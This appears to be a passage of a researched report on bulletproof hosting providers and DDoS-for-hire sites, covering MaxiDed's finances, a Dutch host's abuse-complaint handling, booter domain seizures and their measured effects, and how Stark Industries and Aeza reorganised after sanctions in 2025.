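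MaxiDed's public list of permitted uses included pirated films, unlicensed pharmacies, scanning other people's computers and forging the source address of traffic, which attackers do in some denial-of-service attacks. Before the takedown, one of the researchers asked MaxiDed's staff in a live chat for servers to host malware, spam and botnet control. The staff offered several and explained that they left such uses off the public list.

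MaxiDed's staff often knew what their customers were doing. One customer, whose server had stopped responding after complaints, admitted to running a control server and attack software on it. The staff, who had already given the server a new address, reinstalled it. They told another customer to pay a $300 "abuse fee" to get a suspended server back. When some customers used ordinary servers for abuse, the staff objected only that they should have bought the more expensive kind.

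### Short leases and small profits

Permission to break the rules cost much less than Noroozian and colleagues had expected from earlier anecdotes, which described bulletproof hosting as expensive. The median monthly price of a physical server was $95 without this permission and $146 with it, a markup of 54%. For virtual servers, the prices were $25 and $35, a markup of 40%. Prices did rise with the risk of the permitted use. The table groups servers by their riskiest permitted use.

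| Riskiest permitted use | Median price a month | Median lease | Shut down early | Median days lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abuse | $50 | 91 days | 16% | 10 |
| File sharing, streaming, pirated software, adult content | $67 | 92 days | 18% | 23 |
| Chained private connections (VPNs) and file-sharing servers | $55 | 90 days | 23% | 28 |
| Gambling, pharmacies, link spam, ignoring US copyright notices | $108 | 61 days | 20% | 13 |
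| Scanning | $164 | 46 days | 15% | 3 |
| Forged source addresses | $174 | 31 days | 19% | 6 |

Lawful hosts shut down roughly 19% of the riskiest servers before their leases ended, compared with 16% of the ordinary servers. But the riskiest servers were typically leased for one month and the ordinary ones for three, so the riskiest servers' monthly risk of being shut down was more than three times as high. Customers dealt with this by renting for short periods. When a lawful host shut down one of the riskiest servers early, the customer typically lost six days of the lease, worth about $34 at the median price.

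MaxiDed's customers kept their operations going by treating servers as disposable. The company offered little protection beyond moving files or reinstalling a server for a fee. Noroozian and colleagues suggest calling such companies "agile abuse enablers" instead of "bulletproof".

MaxiDed made little profit. It took in $3.4 million between 2011 and May 2018 and paid $3.1 million to merchants and lawful hosts. That left $280,618, from which it still had to pay for staff, an office and equipment, so its profit was well below this. In 2017 it spent $306,000 more than it received.

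MaxiDed's owners also ran a more profitable business, a file-sharing service called DepFile, on servers rented through MaxiDed. DepFile made a profit of $4.4 million on revenue of $12.9 million, and some of its files were child abuse material. It never paid MaxiDed for the servers and ran up a debt of $399,123. That is roughly as much as MaxiDed could have earned in commission over the whole period, since its 20% share of its merchants' sales would have come to about $397,000. The researchers speculate that MaxiDed's main value to its owners was as a source of cheap servers.

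### Looking for a weak point

Noroozian and colleagues looked for a supplier or service that MaxiDed could not have done without. The lawful hosts were the obvious candidates, since pressure on upstream companies had brought down McColo. Fifteen of them supplied half of the abuse-allowing servers that MaxiDed sold. But its merchants used 394 hosts in all, and the two largest merchants had only five of the top 15 in common, so no single host seems to have offered anything special. A merchant who lost one could have moved to any of several hundred others.

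Supply also far exceeded demand. Merchants listed 14,931 packages that allowed abuse, but customers bought only 3,066 of them, or about 20%. Removing part of the supply would therefore have had little effect.

The merchants were a better target, since two of them accounted for 89% of the abuse-allowing packages and most of the sales (the study gives both 70% and 94%). But they would have been hard to identify. The researchers checked the WHOIS records of a sample of servers at 22 reputable hosts. Only 24% showed that the host had passed the address on to someone else, and none mentioned MaxiDed. In the other 76% of cases, any abuse would have counted against the lawful host, where it made up a small part of the traffic.

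MaxiDed received 44% of all its revenue through WebMoney, an online payment service. In the early years, it would have been badly hurt if WebMoney had refused to serve it. By 2018, MaxiDed had received another 39% in bitcoin, which was catching up with WebMoney. PayPal had become difficult to use during 2015, and MaxiDed dropped it in early 2018, just after adding eight more cryptocurrencies.

Blocklists flagged few of the domains on MaxiDed's servers. In 2017 Spamhaus's domain list flagged 696 of the 3,573 domains, or 19%, and no other list with data for that year flagged more than 2%. The researchers took this as confirmation that blocklisting does little to disrupt abuse. This test is slightly harsh, because about 45% of the abuse-allowing servers that customers rented were in the two groups for file sharing, adult content and VPNs, which lists of phishing and malware sites are not meant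 to cover.

That left the running costs and the platform itself. MaxiDed's margins were so thin that paying its suppliers 9% more would have wiped out its surplus for the whole seven years, and the researchers thought even a small rise might make the business unsustainable.

The accounts give some reason to doubt this. MaxiDed lost a lot of money in 2017 but kept operating, presumably because DepFile was earning more than a million dollars a year. Customers with the riskiest uses were already paying three and a half times the ordinary price, so some of them could probably have paid more. A host would be more vulnerable if it had no profitable sideline and its customers mostly wanted cheap file sharing.

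Seizing the platform worked against MaxiDed, but it took police a lot of effort, including tapping its customer management server for more than two years. Noroozian and colleagues conceded that such operations are hard to repeat, especially on a large scale, but thought this might still be the best option, partly because it could raise costs for other hosts. MaxiDed advertised on the open web, but an operator who seriously feared prosecution would have to hide, which would make finding customers harder and more expensive.

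### After the seizure

According to the Bangkok Post's *Moldovan arrested for running underage porn site* (2018), Thai police detained a Moldovan man whom they suspected of running DepFile. Police arrested another Moldovan in his home country, and the newspaper mentions three more detentions in Bulgaria and the Netherlands. The Dutch National Police's seizure notice, *MaxiDed take down*, accuses the company of renting out servers for spam and denial-of-service attacks.

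Nobody appears to have tracked where MaxiDed's customers went, 6,782 of whom had bought at least one server. Noroozian and colleagues had records only up to the takedown. They expected the merchants to lose whatever MaxiDed still owed them and then move to another marketplace. The customers may not have lost their servers immediately, since the merchants held the accounts with the lawful hosts. But most leases ran for one to three months, so many customers would have needed a new supplier by the end of the summer.

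They had other hosts to choose from. In July 2019, KrebsOnSecurity (2019) described one of the most popular bulletproof hosts, whose operator used the name Yalishanda and had been in business for at least a decade.

The closest measured comparison is the disappearance of Yalishanda, which failed in late April 2026. A court record from that month shows that a Moscow court had placed its operator under house arrest. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) tracked 2,240 domains belonging to customers of Yalishanda's fast-flux service.

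| Status in June 2026 | Domains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Active on Yalishanda's known servers | 1,156 | 52% |
| Active elsewhere | 283 | 13% |
| No longer active | 801 | 36% |

Most of the surviving domains had not needed to move, because nobody had seized the servers. Somebody else may have been running them, or they may have kept working without an operator. Cloudflare, a large and lawful American company, was the most common new host, with 84 domains. Some or all of the 801 inactive domains might have gone offline even without the disruption, since many phishing sites are short-lived and Intel 471 gives no figure for how many would normally disappear in two months.

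An alleged reseller of Yalishanda's service also set up a competing one after the failure, advertising better reliability at the same price. MaxiDed's two big merchants could have done something similar. They already had suppliers, but they would have needed a new way to find customers and take payments.

### The Dutch host's complaint files

The Dutch host was a more traditional business. It owned a data centre, rented servers to thousands of clients, and had fewer than five people answering those clients. Bijmans and colleagues had access to its ticket system and two mailboxes for abuse complaints, covering August 2011 to September 2020.

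The researchers sorted 1,309,540 complaints by keywords and looked for notices the company had sent to clients. They counted a complaint as answered if a notice sent within the next two weeks mentioned the same IP address. One notice could answer many complaints, in one case 1,575. They found 9,227 notices, which answered 34,240 complaints, or 2.6% of the total. Without copyright complaints, the share was 9.7%.

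The table compares the results with the priorities that M3AAWG, an industry group that works against online abuse, recommends to hosts.

| Complaint | Recommended priority | Complaints | Led to a notice | Median time to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse material and other harmful content | Critical | 9,247 | 45.6% | 0 hours |
| Botnet control and denial-of-service attacks | High | 9,480 | 11.1% | 28 hours |
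| Malware, phishing and password guessing | Medium | 146,572 | 8.6% | 68 hours |
| Spam | Low | 40,118 | 19.0% | 34 hours |
| Port scanning and comment spam | Very low | 68,546 | 3.9% | 47 hours |
| Copyright and trademarks | Depends on the country | 1,000,730 | 0.4% | 124 hours |

The company mostly followed the recommended order, except for spam. It was more than twice as likely to pass on a complaint about spam as one about malware or phishing, which do more harm.

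These rates measure notices, not removals. A notice can even help a criminal. Recorded Future (2021) points out that a bulletproof host may warn customers about a complaint early so that they can change their operations and avoid downtime. The Dutch host did something similar when representatives of the English Premier League complained about a client's streams. It asked the client's permission to give the server a new, "more offshore" address. Other notices led clients to delete child abuse material.

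### Which complaints it acted on

Spam got so much attention because of Spamhaus, which first lists only the spammer's IP address. If the host doesn't act, Spamhaus can extend the listing to the surrounding block and then to the host's whole network. The company let this happen at least once. In December 2011 it told a client that it hadn't cared about the first listings, but that Spamhaus had now blocked all its addresses and thousands of people could not send email. That gave it good reason to act quickly, and over the nine years 60% of Spamhaus's spam complaints led to a notice.

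The identity of the complainant mattered even within a single category.

| Complainant | Subject | Led to a notice |
|---|---|---|
| Users of the host's own takedown website | Child abuse material | 94% |
| Spamhaus | Botnet control servers | 84% |
| Spamhaus | Scanning and comment spam | 83% |
| Netcraft, a takedown service | Phishing | 72% |
| PhishLabs, a takedown service | Phishing | 54% |
| Dutch child abuse hotline | Child abuse material | 24% |
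| Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline | Child abuse material | 16% |
| NetResult, a copyright service | Copyright | 0.3% |

The host also sent 93 notices in response to complaints forwarded by Level 3, a large network with which it exchanged traffic. The complaints concerned breaches of Level 3's own rules. Bijmans and colleagues suspect that the host was afraid of losing the connection.

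It took outgoing denial-of-service attacks seriously for a similar reason, since they slowed down its other clients. It monitored its network for them and sometimes acted without a complaint. It cut off four clients over such attacks, and the researchers found no terminations for any other kind of abuse. One reseller kept its account despite more than 18,000 complaints about malware, phishing and password guessing. The company switched off all of another reseller's servers in 2014 and accused it of offering bulletproof hosting, though it soon took the reseller back.

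The company responded to legal threats when they were credible. It ignored most copyright holders and told one client that the US law they cited did not apply to the company. But it gave clients only 12 to 24 hours to deal with complaints from lawyers or from BREIN, a Dutch copyright organisation, because "we cannot afford problems with these people". After the Premier League took legal action in 2018, the company also had to reconsider its policy of moving football streams to new addresses.

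Government pressure seems to have had the largest effect. The share of complaints about child abuse material that led to a notice rose to 66% in 2019 and 85% in 2020, when the Dutch justice ministry was pressing hosts to remove such material. The company also set up the takedown website at the top of the table. It told clients that it was passing on these complaints only because the authorities demanded it, and that "we don't want to play judge ourselves".

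Some of that rise may come from how the researchers counted. They could not match 3,120 notices to any complaint, so they treated each as an answered complaint. The company had probably deleted complaints from its mailboxes in 2019 and 2020, which would inflate the share it appeared to answer in those years. A real change still seems likely, because the increase is so large and the takedown website was so clearly a response to pressure.

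Individual complainants had almost no influence. Fail2Ban, a program that blocks repeated login attempts and can automatically complain to the host, generated at least 57,562 complaints, but these rarely led to a notice. The operator of one decoy server reported comment spam 30,467 times and never got a response. One client drew 29,623 complaints in two years, mostly about scanning, but seems to have been treated no differently from others.

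The host also passed on most phishing complaints from Netcraft and PhishLabs, which could not disconnect it or block its network, so fear of losing business does not fully explain its behavior. Both companies check each case and supply detailed evidence, and Netcraft monitors a page until it is gone. A complaint that is easy to verify and certain to be repeated may be less trouble to forward than to ignore. Even so, the host kept a mailbox folder for ignoring Netcraft's complaints about fake shops.

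All this comes from one host, and Bijmans and colleagues are reluctant to generalise from it. The figures also can't separate a complainant's influence from the quality of its complaints, because Spamhaus had both power and good evidence. The records end on the day of the raid, so they don't show whether the raid changed anything. In November 2025, the company was still on Spamhaus's list of networks to avoid.

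### Intent and the view from outside

Police, researchers and journalists had called the Dutch host bulletproof. Bijmans and colleagues object to applying that label on outside evidence alone, because it implies intent. In the tickets, they found that the company made the least possible effort and cared mainly about its own business, but they found no evidence that it had planned from the start to enable abuse.

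Whether the Dutch host was bulletproof depends partly on the definition. The company knew about a great deal of abuse and ignored most complaints, which is enough under the broad definition. It would not clearly meet CISA's narrower one, which requires a host to market itself to criminals. MaxiDed meets both because it sold permission for abuse as a product. Mahjoub places hosts on a spectrum from good through abused to bulletproof, and the Dutch host belongs somewhere between abused and bulletproof.

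The Dutch host changed its behaviour when tolerating a client became more expensive than losing one. But MaxiDed could not have stopped tolerating abuse without giving up most of its business, because by 2018 two thirds of its customers had bought servers that allowed it.

Outsiders would have had trouble telling the Dutch host from a respectable one. Earlier studies had suggested that malicious networks announce address blocks only briefly, replace them often and split them into small pieces. Bijmans and colleagues compared the company with three other hosts of bad reputation and three reputable Dutch ones. Of its address announcements, 43% lasted less than six months, a lower share than at any of the other six. Its addresses were also no more fragmented than those of two of the reputable companies. However, the hosts with bad reputations withdrew large parts of their address space every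 year, possibly to escape blocklists, while the reputable ones withdrew very little. Because the study compared only seven companies, this difference is at most a promising lead for telling such hosts apart.

MaxiDed would not have appeared in such a comparison because it had no network of its own to measure. For the same reason, Spamhaus could not have blocked MaxiDed the way it blocked the Dutch host's whole network. It could only have listed addresses belonging to a lawful host. That host might then have closed the merchant's account, but the merchant could have rented the next server from another host.

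## DDoS-for-hire sites, seized in 2022 and 2023

Nobody appears to have tracked the customers of CyberBunker or MaxiDed after police closed those hosts. The best record of what customers and operators do after a seizure comes from websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. The FBI seized the domain names of dozens of these sites in December 2022 and May 2023, when researchers were already counting the sites' attacks. The sites rented out the means to commit crimes, as bulletproof hosts do, although they were not hosts themselves, and the police removed only one part of the business. Over half of the sites seized in December came back, typically within a day, but with far fewer visitors.

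### What the sites sell

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a target with traffic from many machines at once. On a DDoS-for-hire site, or booter, anyone can open an account and order an attack within minutes. Subscriptions cost from a few dollars to several hundred a month, depending on the volume of traffic and the length of the attacks, according to Krebs on Security (2023). A typical attack lasts five to ten minutes and can overwhelm a home connection or an unprotected website, but rarely a major site. Some customers want to knock an opponent out of an online game, and some are teenagers disrupting a school exam.

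Booters often claim to let customers test their own networks. According to the Justice Department's *Federal Prosecutors in Alaska and Los Angeles Charge 6 Defendants*, the FBI rejected this claim after reading thousands of messages between operators and customers, which showed that both sides knew the targets belonged to other people.

Many booters use a method called reflection. They send small requests to misconfigured machines and forge the victim's address as the sender's, so the machines send much larger replies to the victim. The website only takes the orders, while other servers send the forged requests. Some small booters have no attack servers and pass their orders to a larger booter. Seizing a domain name therefore removes the address where customers place orders, but leaves the operator with the software and the means of attack.

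### The seizures and the data

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating, by Vu and colleagues' count. US prosecutors charged six people, and British police arrested an 18-year-old. On 5 May 2023 the FBI seized another 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain in December.

Some of the researchers had helped the police prepare by testing and ranking booters every week. The police redirected visitors from the seized domains to a warning page that the researchers hosted. By the end of July 2023 the page had logged 20.7 million requests, or about 1.8 million visits after the researchers grouped the requests and removed automated traffic.

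This log began only with the seizures and did not cover the replacement sites. The researchers used estimates from Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic, for those sites and for the period before December. Similarweb's figures were lower than the log's but rose and fell with them (correlation 0.81). The researchers also had more than 47 million attack records, weekly attack totals from 207 booters' own websites, 1,704 forum posts and 34,438 Telegram messages.

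### Back within a day or two

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Booters seized | 48 | 11 |
| Booters that returned | 25 (52%) | 11 (100%) |
| Median time from seizure to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Median time from registering a new domain to return | 8 hours | 2 hours |

Most of the new domains changed only the ending of the old one, as when cyberstress.us became cyberstress.org. Some operators had bought spare domains in advance. In May, operators took longer overall to return, but they got their sites working faster once they had registered a domain, presumably because they had done it before.

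The May seizures hit the most persistent part of the market, since nine of the 11 operators had already come back once. The 100% return rate therefore does not show that seizures had become useless against booters in general. Of the 23 booters that stayed away after December, two had operators who openly gave up. One offered the source code for sale, and the seized booters' channels also carried advertisements for freelance programming work.

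### Why the customers did not follow

Before the December 2022 seizures, the seized domains received 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day. Two weeks after the seizures, their replacements received about 5,000. Vu and colleagues put the drop at 80 to 90%, although these rounded figures imply 75 to 80%. The replacements that appeared after the May 2023 seizures attracted hardly any visitors. *Taking Down Booters*, the researchers' own summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, says that "speed did not translate into success".

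Operators could return quickly because they needed only a new domain. But customers had to learn the new address, which most booters announced only on Telegram. The researchers had accounts with the seized booters and never received an email about a new site. Booters were also disappearing from search results, and a major directory of them had shut itself down after the December seizures. Customers who did find the new site had to register again, because many operators had erased their records for safety.

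Many customers probably knew of no alternative. Of the roughly 653,000 IP addresses that reached the warning page, 75% connected to only one seized domain. Few visitors seem to have been experienced criminals, since only about 2% of visits came through a public proxy that hid the visitor's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. Inexperienced customers may also have been easier to frighten off. Over the next two months, messages in the seized booters' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 a week to 300.

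Srizbi's infected machines had searched for their operator automatically, whereas a booter's customers had to hear about the new address and decide to trust it. Some customers, however, had automated their orders. Months after the December seizures, one account was still sending about 500 attack orders a day to a domain that no longer worked, probably because its owner was reselling attacks and had not noticed.

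However, visits are an imperfect measure of customers. The researchers had no sales records, and some of the visitors who stopped coming may never have paid for an attack.

### How far attacks fell

Vu and colleagues fitted a negative binomial regression, a model for counts that vary widely, to each set of weekly attack totals to separate the effect of the seizures from trend and season. The model includes a term that applies only in the weeks after a seizure, and its coefficient measures how far attacks departed from the number otherwise expected. In data from Hopscotch, a network of decoy servers, the coefficient was −0.499, meaning that attacks were at 61% (e^−0.499) of the expected number.

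The table gives the results for December 2022. The adjusted falls and their 95% confidence intervals are calculated from the published coefficients. Reflection attacks exploit the UDP protocol, and TCP attacks mostly use other methods.

| Data | Weekly attacks, before and after | Unadjusted fall | Adjusted fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoy servers, UDP | 45,000 to 25,000 | 44% | 39% (3 to 62%) |
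| AmpPot decoy servers, UDP | 80,000 to 40,000 | 50% | 43% (13 to 63%) |
| Netscout, a security company, UDP | 100,000 to 70,000 | 30% | 16% (4 to 26%) |
| Netscout, TCP | 300,000 to 240,000 | 20% | 1% (not significant) |
| Booters' own totals, all types | 55 million to 45 million | 18% | 13% (5 to 20%) |

Vu and colleagues summarise the fall as 20 to 40%. The adjusted figures suggest it may have been smaller, especially in the two datasets that cover more than reflection attacks. The booters' own totals are more than a hundred times Netscout's, so they are better evidence of whether attacks rose or fell than of how many there were.

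The researchers say even the adjusted figures may be too high. They tried different lengths for the period after the seizure and kept those that fitted well, which can make an effect look clearer than it is. Christmas is also hard to rule out as a cause. In Netscout's data, UDP attacks fell by about 18% at Christmas 2021 without any seizures, slightly more than the adjusted fall a year later. The researchers still think the seizures contributed, because all four sources recorded a significant drop in December 2022.

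The drop lasted six weeks at most, and attacks in the Hopscotch data then rose above their earlier level. The May seizures had no statistically significant effect in any dataset, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect, since AmpPot's coefficient implies a 33% fall and Hopscotch's implies a 27% rise.

If the returned booters had lost most of their customers, they cannot explain the recovery. The two largest booters, which accounted for over half of all self-reported attacks, escaped both rounds of seizures but did not grow unusually fast afterwards. Most of the recovery came from new, smaller booters. Enough people still wanted to buy attacks, but the researchers don't know how many of the new booters' customers had used the seized ones, because they could follow visitors between seized domains but not to sites that were still working.

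### The seizures of December 2018

Four years earlier, the FBI had seized 15 booter domains just before Christmas, and prosecutors had charged three people. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) found that attacks then ran 32% below the expected level for ten weeks. Vu and colleagues, some of whom worked on both studies, say the 2018 recovery took about six weeks, but the earlier paper's figure is ten.

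The effect may have lasted longer in 2018 because the FBI closed two of the three largest booters. The third ended up with about 60% of the market. Growth resumed in March, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name.

According to RIPE Labs, another team measured traffic at an internet exchange and two internet providers. It found that less traffic went from booters to the machines that reflect attacks, but that neither the traffic reaching victims nor the number of attacks fell significantly. Collier and colleagues suggest that this team missed part of the effect because it had only four months of data and could not correct for the season. Their own series is longer, so they could correct for the season better, but it comes from decoy servers rather than the networks that carried the attacks.

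### Fake booters and advertisements

The police also tried to make customers afraid to buy. Before the December 2022 seizures, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) set up fake booters. People who registered got no attack tools, and investigators collected their details, according to Krebs on Security (2023). The sites then showed them a warning that DDoS attacks are illegal, and police visited a few of them. The NCA revealed the operation in March 2023 so that anyone considering a new booter would wonder whether the police ran it.

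The National Crime Agency said several thousand people had accessed its fake sites. Vu and colleagues estimate 7,001 visits over two months, with a peak of 1,234 on 30 December. Each fake site attracted about four times as many visits as the average seized or returned site, but interest faded within about a week. On Hack Forums, a large hacking forum, some users warned others about the trap, and fear of arrest was more common than five years earlier. But the posts were few, and the fake sites coincided with seizures and arrests, so the separate effect of the fake sites is unknown.

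The evidence for adverts is better. From December 2017 to June 2018, the NCA paid for Google adverts that warned people in the UK when they searched for booters. Collier and colleagues compared attacks on the UK with attacks on the US, where Google did not show the adverts. Attacks on both countries had been growing in 2017. During the campaign, growth sped up in the US but stopped in the UK, where it resumed after August. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. But Vu and colleagues found that similar adverts had mixed results in other European countries, so the British result may not hold everywhere.

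Making booters harder to find may also reduce attacks. In October 2016 Hack Forums closed its section for booters and banned their adverts. Attacks fell by 30% for 13 weeks, the longest effect that Collier and colleagues measured. Police had also arrested several booter operators in the preceding weeks, which may have contributed to the fall.

### Seizures since 2024

Police have continued to seize booter domains, including 27 in December 2024 and nine in May 2025. During the May action, Polish police arrested four operators, several of whom had run sites that were seized earlier, according to the Justice Department's *Law Enforcement Seizes 9 DDoS-for-Hire Webpages as Part of Global Crackdown*.

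In April 2026 police in 21 countries took down 53 domains, arrested four people and sent more than 75,000 warnings to customers, according to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions. The Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* reports that US investigators also searched the servers behind some of the sites. In The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026), Europol described a new "prevention phase" that included search adverts aimed at young people, the removal of more than 100 links from search results, and warnings posted on the blockchains customers use for payment.

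Nobody appears to have published measurements of these later actions comparable to those for 2022 and 2023. One case suggests that a booter can do well for years after losing a domain. The FBI seized a domain belonging to NightmareStresser in 2022 and acted against the service again in September 2026. Security experts cited by Greig (2026) in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* said it had more than 550,000 users by then. Some of those accounts may date from before the first seizure, but Alaska Native News (2026) reported in *FBI Seizes DDoS-for-Hire Domains as Part of Continuing District of Alaska Crackdown* that customers had used the service for hundreds of thousands of actual or attempted attacks since 2022. Vu and colleagues' traffic data end in September 2023, so they would have missed any customers who came back later.

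## Stark Industries and Aeza: sanctions, renaming and a raid, 2025 to 2026

A hosting provider's customers don't have to find it again when it changes its name, because their servers keep running, whereas a booter that lost its domain name lost most of its customers, who had to find the new address themselves. Stark Industries Solutions, a host popular with pro-Russian hackers, changed its name in 2025 when the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Six weeks later the US imposed sanctions on the Russian host Aeza, which then also changed its name. Neither seems to have suffered a serious interruption. In May 2026 Dutch investigators seized more than 800 servers in a raid on Stark's successor. The successor's network shrank, but it was still used to probe other people's computers for weaknesses.

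### A brand with two connections

Stark registered in Britain on 10 February 2022, two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Two Moldovan brothers, Ivan and Iurie Neculiti, founded it and also ran another host, PQ.Hosting. According to Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025), Stark was mainly a label under which resellers could sell PQ.Hosting's servers. Stark's users included NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that organises denial-of-service attacks, and the criminal group FIN7.

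KrebsOnSecurity identified Stark's two main connections to the rest of the internet as PQ.Hosting and MIRhosting, a provider based in the Netherlands. On 20 May 2025 the EU sanctioned Stark and both brothers for enabling Russian cyberattacks and disinformation, but not MIRhosting. The decision mentioned PQ.Hosting several times but did not sanction it, which Recorded Future thinks may have been a critical gap.

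The sanctions froze assets and barred people and companies in the EU from helping Stark. Unlike the US court order against 3FN, they did not require particular data centres or upstream providers to disconnect Stark.

### The transfers of spring 2025

Stark had begun to move before the sanctions arrived. The dates up to June come from Recorded Future, and the last two from GreyNoise, a company whose sensors record who is scanning the internet.

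| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 February | UFO Hosting registers as a company in Russia |
| 13 April | Most of Stark's Russian address blocks pass to UFO Hosting |
| 8 May | Radio Free Europe's Moldovan service reports, from a leaked EU document, that the brothers are about to face sanctions |
| 13 May | A new Moldovan company, PQ Hosting Plus, appears in the European address registry |
| 16 May | Stark's AS number, AS44477, now belongs to PQ Hosting Plus |
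| 20 May | The EU sanctions Stark and the brothers |
| 28 May | A Dutch company, WorkTitans, appears in the registry |
| 29 May | PQ.Hosting announces that it has ceased to exist and that a new brand, THE.Hosting, has taken over; address blocks start passing to WorkTitans |
| 24 June | WorkTitans has a new AS number, AS209847 |
| 25 August | Malicious traffic from the new network begins to climb |
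| 10 November | The old network is almost silent |

The leak of 8 May gave the brothers twelve days' notice, and the creation of PQ Hosting Plus five days later looks like a response to it. But the transfers to UFO Hosting took place almost a month before the leak, so it can't have prompted them. Recorded Future thinks Stark may have expected sanctions by April. Stark could have had an earlier tip, or it could have guessed from a year of press reports about its role in Russian attacks.

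The most important step was moving the business to WorkTitans, a Dutch company with no obvious link to the brothers. It entered the registry eight days after the EU imposed sanctions. PQ Hosting Plus would have been a poor disguise because it still carried the brothers' old brand.

### Registry entries and network fingerprints

PQ.Hosting said that THE.Hosting had new owners and managers. Recorded Future checked this claim against the public database of RIPE NCC, the organisation that hands out AS numbers and address blocks in Europe. Every entry lists a maintainer, an account whose holder can change it. The maintainer accounts for PQ Hosting Plus, UFO Hosting and WorkTitans all used the same email address. Recorded Future linked the address to Dmitrii Miasnikov, a Russian network operator, because somebody had used it in 2020 to submit nominations for RIPE NCC's board in his name.

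The shared address shows that the three companies had a common administrator, but not that they had a common owner. Miasnikov also had ties to a Russian company that sells registry services to other hosts, so he may have been a contractor. Other records make a coincidence unlikely, though. All 17 address blocks registered to UFO Hosting had come from Stark. A Stark domain name beginning with "bill-migration-db" pointed to a server at UFO Hosting. Another address block passed from Stark to PQ Hosting Plus and then to WorkTitans.

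WorkTitans presented itself as a recruitment firm, but the vacancy search on its website did not work. KrebsOnSecurity obtained its incorporation document, which dates the company to 2019 and contains Youssef Zinad's email address. Zinad had also used a MIRhosting email address, and MIRhosting's owner, Andrey Nesterenko, had once introduced him as part of its legal team. WorkTitans, Stark's new host, therefore seemed to belong to an associate of MIRhosting, the upstream provider that the EU had overlooked.

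GreyNoise compared the traffic its sensors received from the old and new networks and found nearly identical kinds of scanning and attack. The two networks had 24 VPN services in common. Many of their machines' fingerprints also matched. These fingerprints are calculated from the settings a machine uses when it opens a connection, which depend on its hardware and operating system.

Traffic of this kind mostly comes from a host's customers, so GreyNoise's results show that customers and equipment moved together. The results would look much the same if an honest buyer had taken over the whole business, but the registry records make that hard to believe. GreyNoise's results in turn make up for a weakness in the registry records.

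Stark survived the sanctions but lost some customers. GreyNoise lists 11 VPN services that had not followed Stark to the new network and nine that were new there. Commenting on a September 2025 KrebsOnSecurity article, a reader who ran several servers described a large drop in malicious traffic from Stark and said most of it had reappeared at unrelated hosts. The reader guessed that customers had "got cold feet". This is one anonymous person's account from the middle of the handover.

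By GreyNoise's measurements, the old network was busiest from 18 August to 15 September, three months after the sanctions. ELLIO, a security company with its own decoy servers, counted more than 7,300 of the old network's addresses on 30 August alone, according to its report *Sanctioned, Seized, Still Scanning*. Its servers had first recorded traffic from the new network on 5 August, and by November and December that network was producing over two million scanning sessions a month. The operators ran both networks at the same time and chose when to move the traffic.

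### Aeza moved without a leak

Aeza, founded in 2021 and based in St Petersburg, rented servers to ransomware gangs and operators of password-stealing malware. The US Treasury sanctioned it and several affiliates on 1 July 2025. According to a November 2025 report by Recorded Future, a Serbian company called Smart Digital Ideas appeared in the European registry on the evening of the sanctions and began receiving Aeza's American address resources within 24 hours. A British company, Hypercore, appeared on 3 July and got an address block the next day. On 7 July Smart Digital Ideas received its own AS number. The registry entry lists Aeza International, one of the sanctioned companies, as its sponsor.

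Silent Push, another security company, tracked the main network. Hypercore received the number AS211522 on 10 July, and Aeza's address ranges began moving there on 20 July. The new network grew unusually fast, holding more than 2,100 addresses by the time of Silent Push's report.

Smart Digital Ideas got its AS number four business days after it registered, in line with CISA's figure of two to five. WorkTitans seems to have needed only a day or so after joining the registry under its own name. Registration did not hold these hosts back, since Aeza's ranges started to move ten days after Hypercore had its number, and Stark waited about two months before shifting much traffic to AS209847.

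Aeza's case suggests that Stark's advance warning made less difference than headlines about the leak implied. Stark began reorganising more than five weeks before it was sanctioned. Aeza had no leaked list to go by, as far as anyone has reported, yet it had a new network running within three weeks of its sanctions. Warning would have mattered more if the sanctions had taken servers offline, as the order against 3FN did. A host that is only sanctioned can reorganise afterwards while its servers keep earning money.

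The comparison is imperfect. Russian police had arrested Aeza's founders in April, so the company had reason to expect some kind of trouble and may have prepared for it.

### Upstream providers outside the sanctions

Both hosts also needed an upstream provider willing to carry the renamed networks. According to Recorded Future, the British provider DataCamp had already ended its contract with Aeza after a July 2024 investigation by Qurium, a Swedish digital rights foundation, linked Aeza to a Russian disinformation campaign. Qurium's *Disinformation, Malware and Drugs* reports that several upstream providers cut off the networks it had exposed. Aeza replaced DataCamp with the German company aurologic and told its customers so in August 2024.

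In November 2025, after the sanctions, Aurologic still carried about half of the address blocks belonging to Aeza International, Aeza Group's British company. Aurologic's chief executive, Joseph Hofmann, argued on a hosting forum that Aeza Group, the Russian parent company, was not a customer. That was accurate, as far as Recorded Future could tell, but Aeza International was also on the US sanctions list. Hofmann had told journalists in 2024 that he would act only if the authorities formally contacted him. If he threw everyone out, he said, "at some point I won't make any sales".

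German and EU law largely supported him. A company that only carries traffic generally has no duty to monitor its customers unless it actually knows of illegal use. Under Aurologic's terms, the company forwards a valid complaint to the customer and may block the address concerned if nothing happens within 24 hours. US and British sanctions don't directly bind a German company. The US, Britain and Australia imposed further sanctions in November 2025, but VSquare later reported that Aeza was still not on the EU's list and that the European Commission would not comment on whether it would be added.

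Hosts like these may depend heavily on a few upstream providers. Recorded Future found more than a dozen suspect networks that connected to the internet through aurologic, and some had no other connection.

| Host | Address blocks carried by aurologic |
|---|---|
| Aeza International | About half |
| Railnet | About 95% of 19 |
| Global-Data System IT | All 11 |
| Femo IT Solutions | Both of its 2 |

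If aurologic had dropped all its customers of this kind at once, the last two would have gone offline immediately, as McColo did. Aeza would have lost half its routes but could have sent that traffic through its other providers. The effect might not have lasted, since Aeza moved to aurologic after DataCamp withdrew in 2024.

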